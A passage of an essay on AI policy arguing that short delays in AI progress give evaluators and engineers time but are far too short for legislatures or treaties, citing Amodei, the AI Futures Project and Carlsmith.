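Governments also need time, because laws are slow to pass. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If the present trend continued, time horizons would grow a hundredfold in the two years it can take to pass a law. At half the speed, they would grow tenfold. Legislators would still be writing rules for systems they hadn't seen, but they would have a better chance of guessing what those systems could do.

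The delays so far are much too short for countries to agree on new laws or a treaty. Engineers can improve a company's security in six weeks, and evaluators can learn something about a new model in 14 days, but a legislature can seldom do much in that time. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by only about two months. Anyone who wants a later Singularity to allow time for laws or a treaty has to ask for a delay of years.

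Extra time also doesn't guarantee that institutions will prepare. Carlsmith expects political will to grow as people see AI change their own lives and as evidence of danger accumulates. If so, slower progress could also delay the point at which governments take the problem seriously, and some of the extra time would be spent waiting for that. Governments had plenty of time in the quieter years before 2023 but did little to prepare. The hotline and the accord both came in a year of very rapid progress and alarming incidents.
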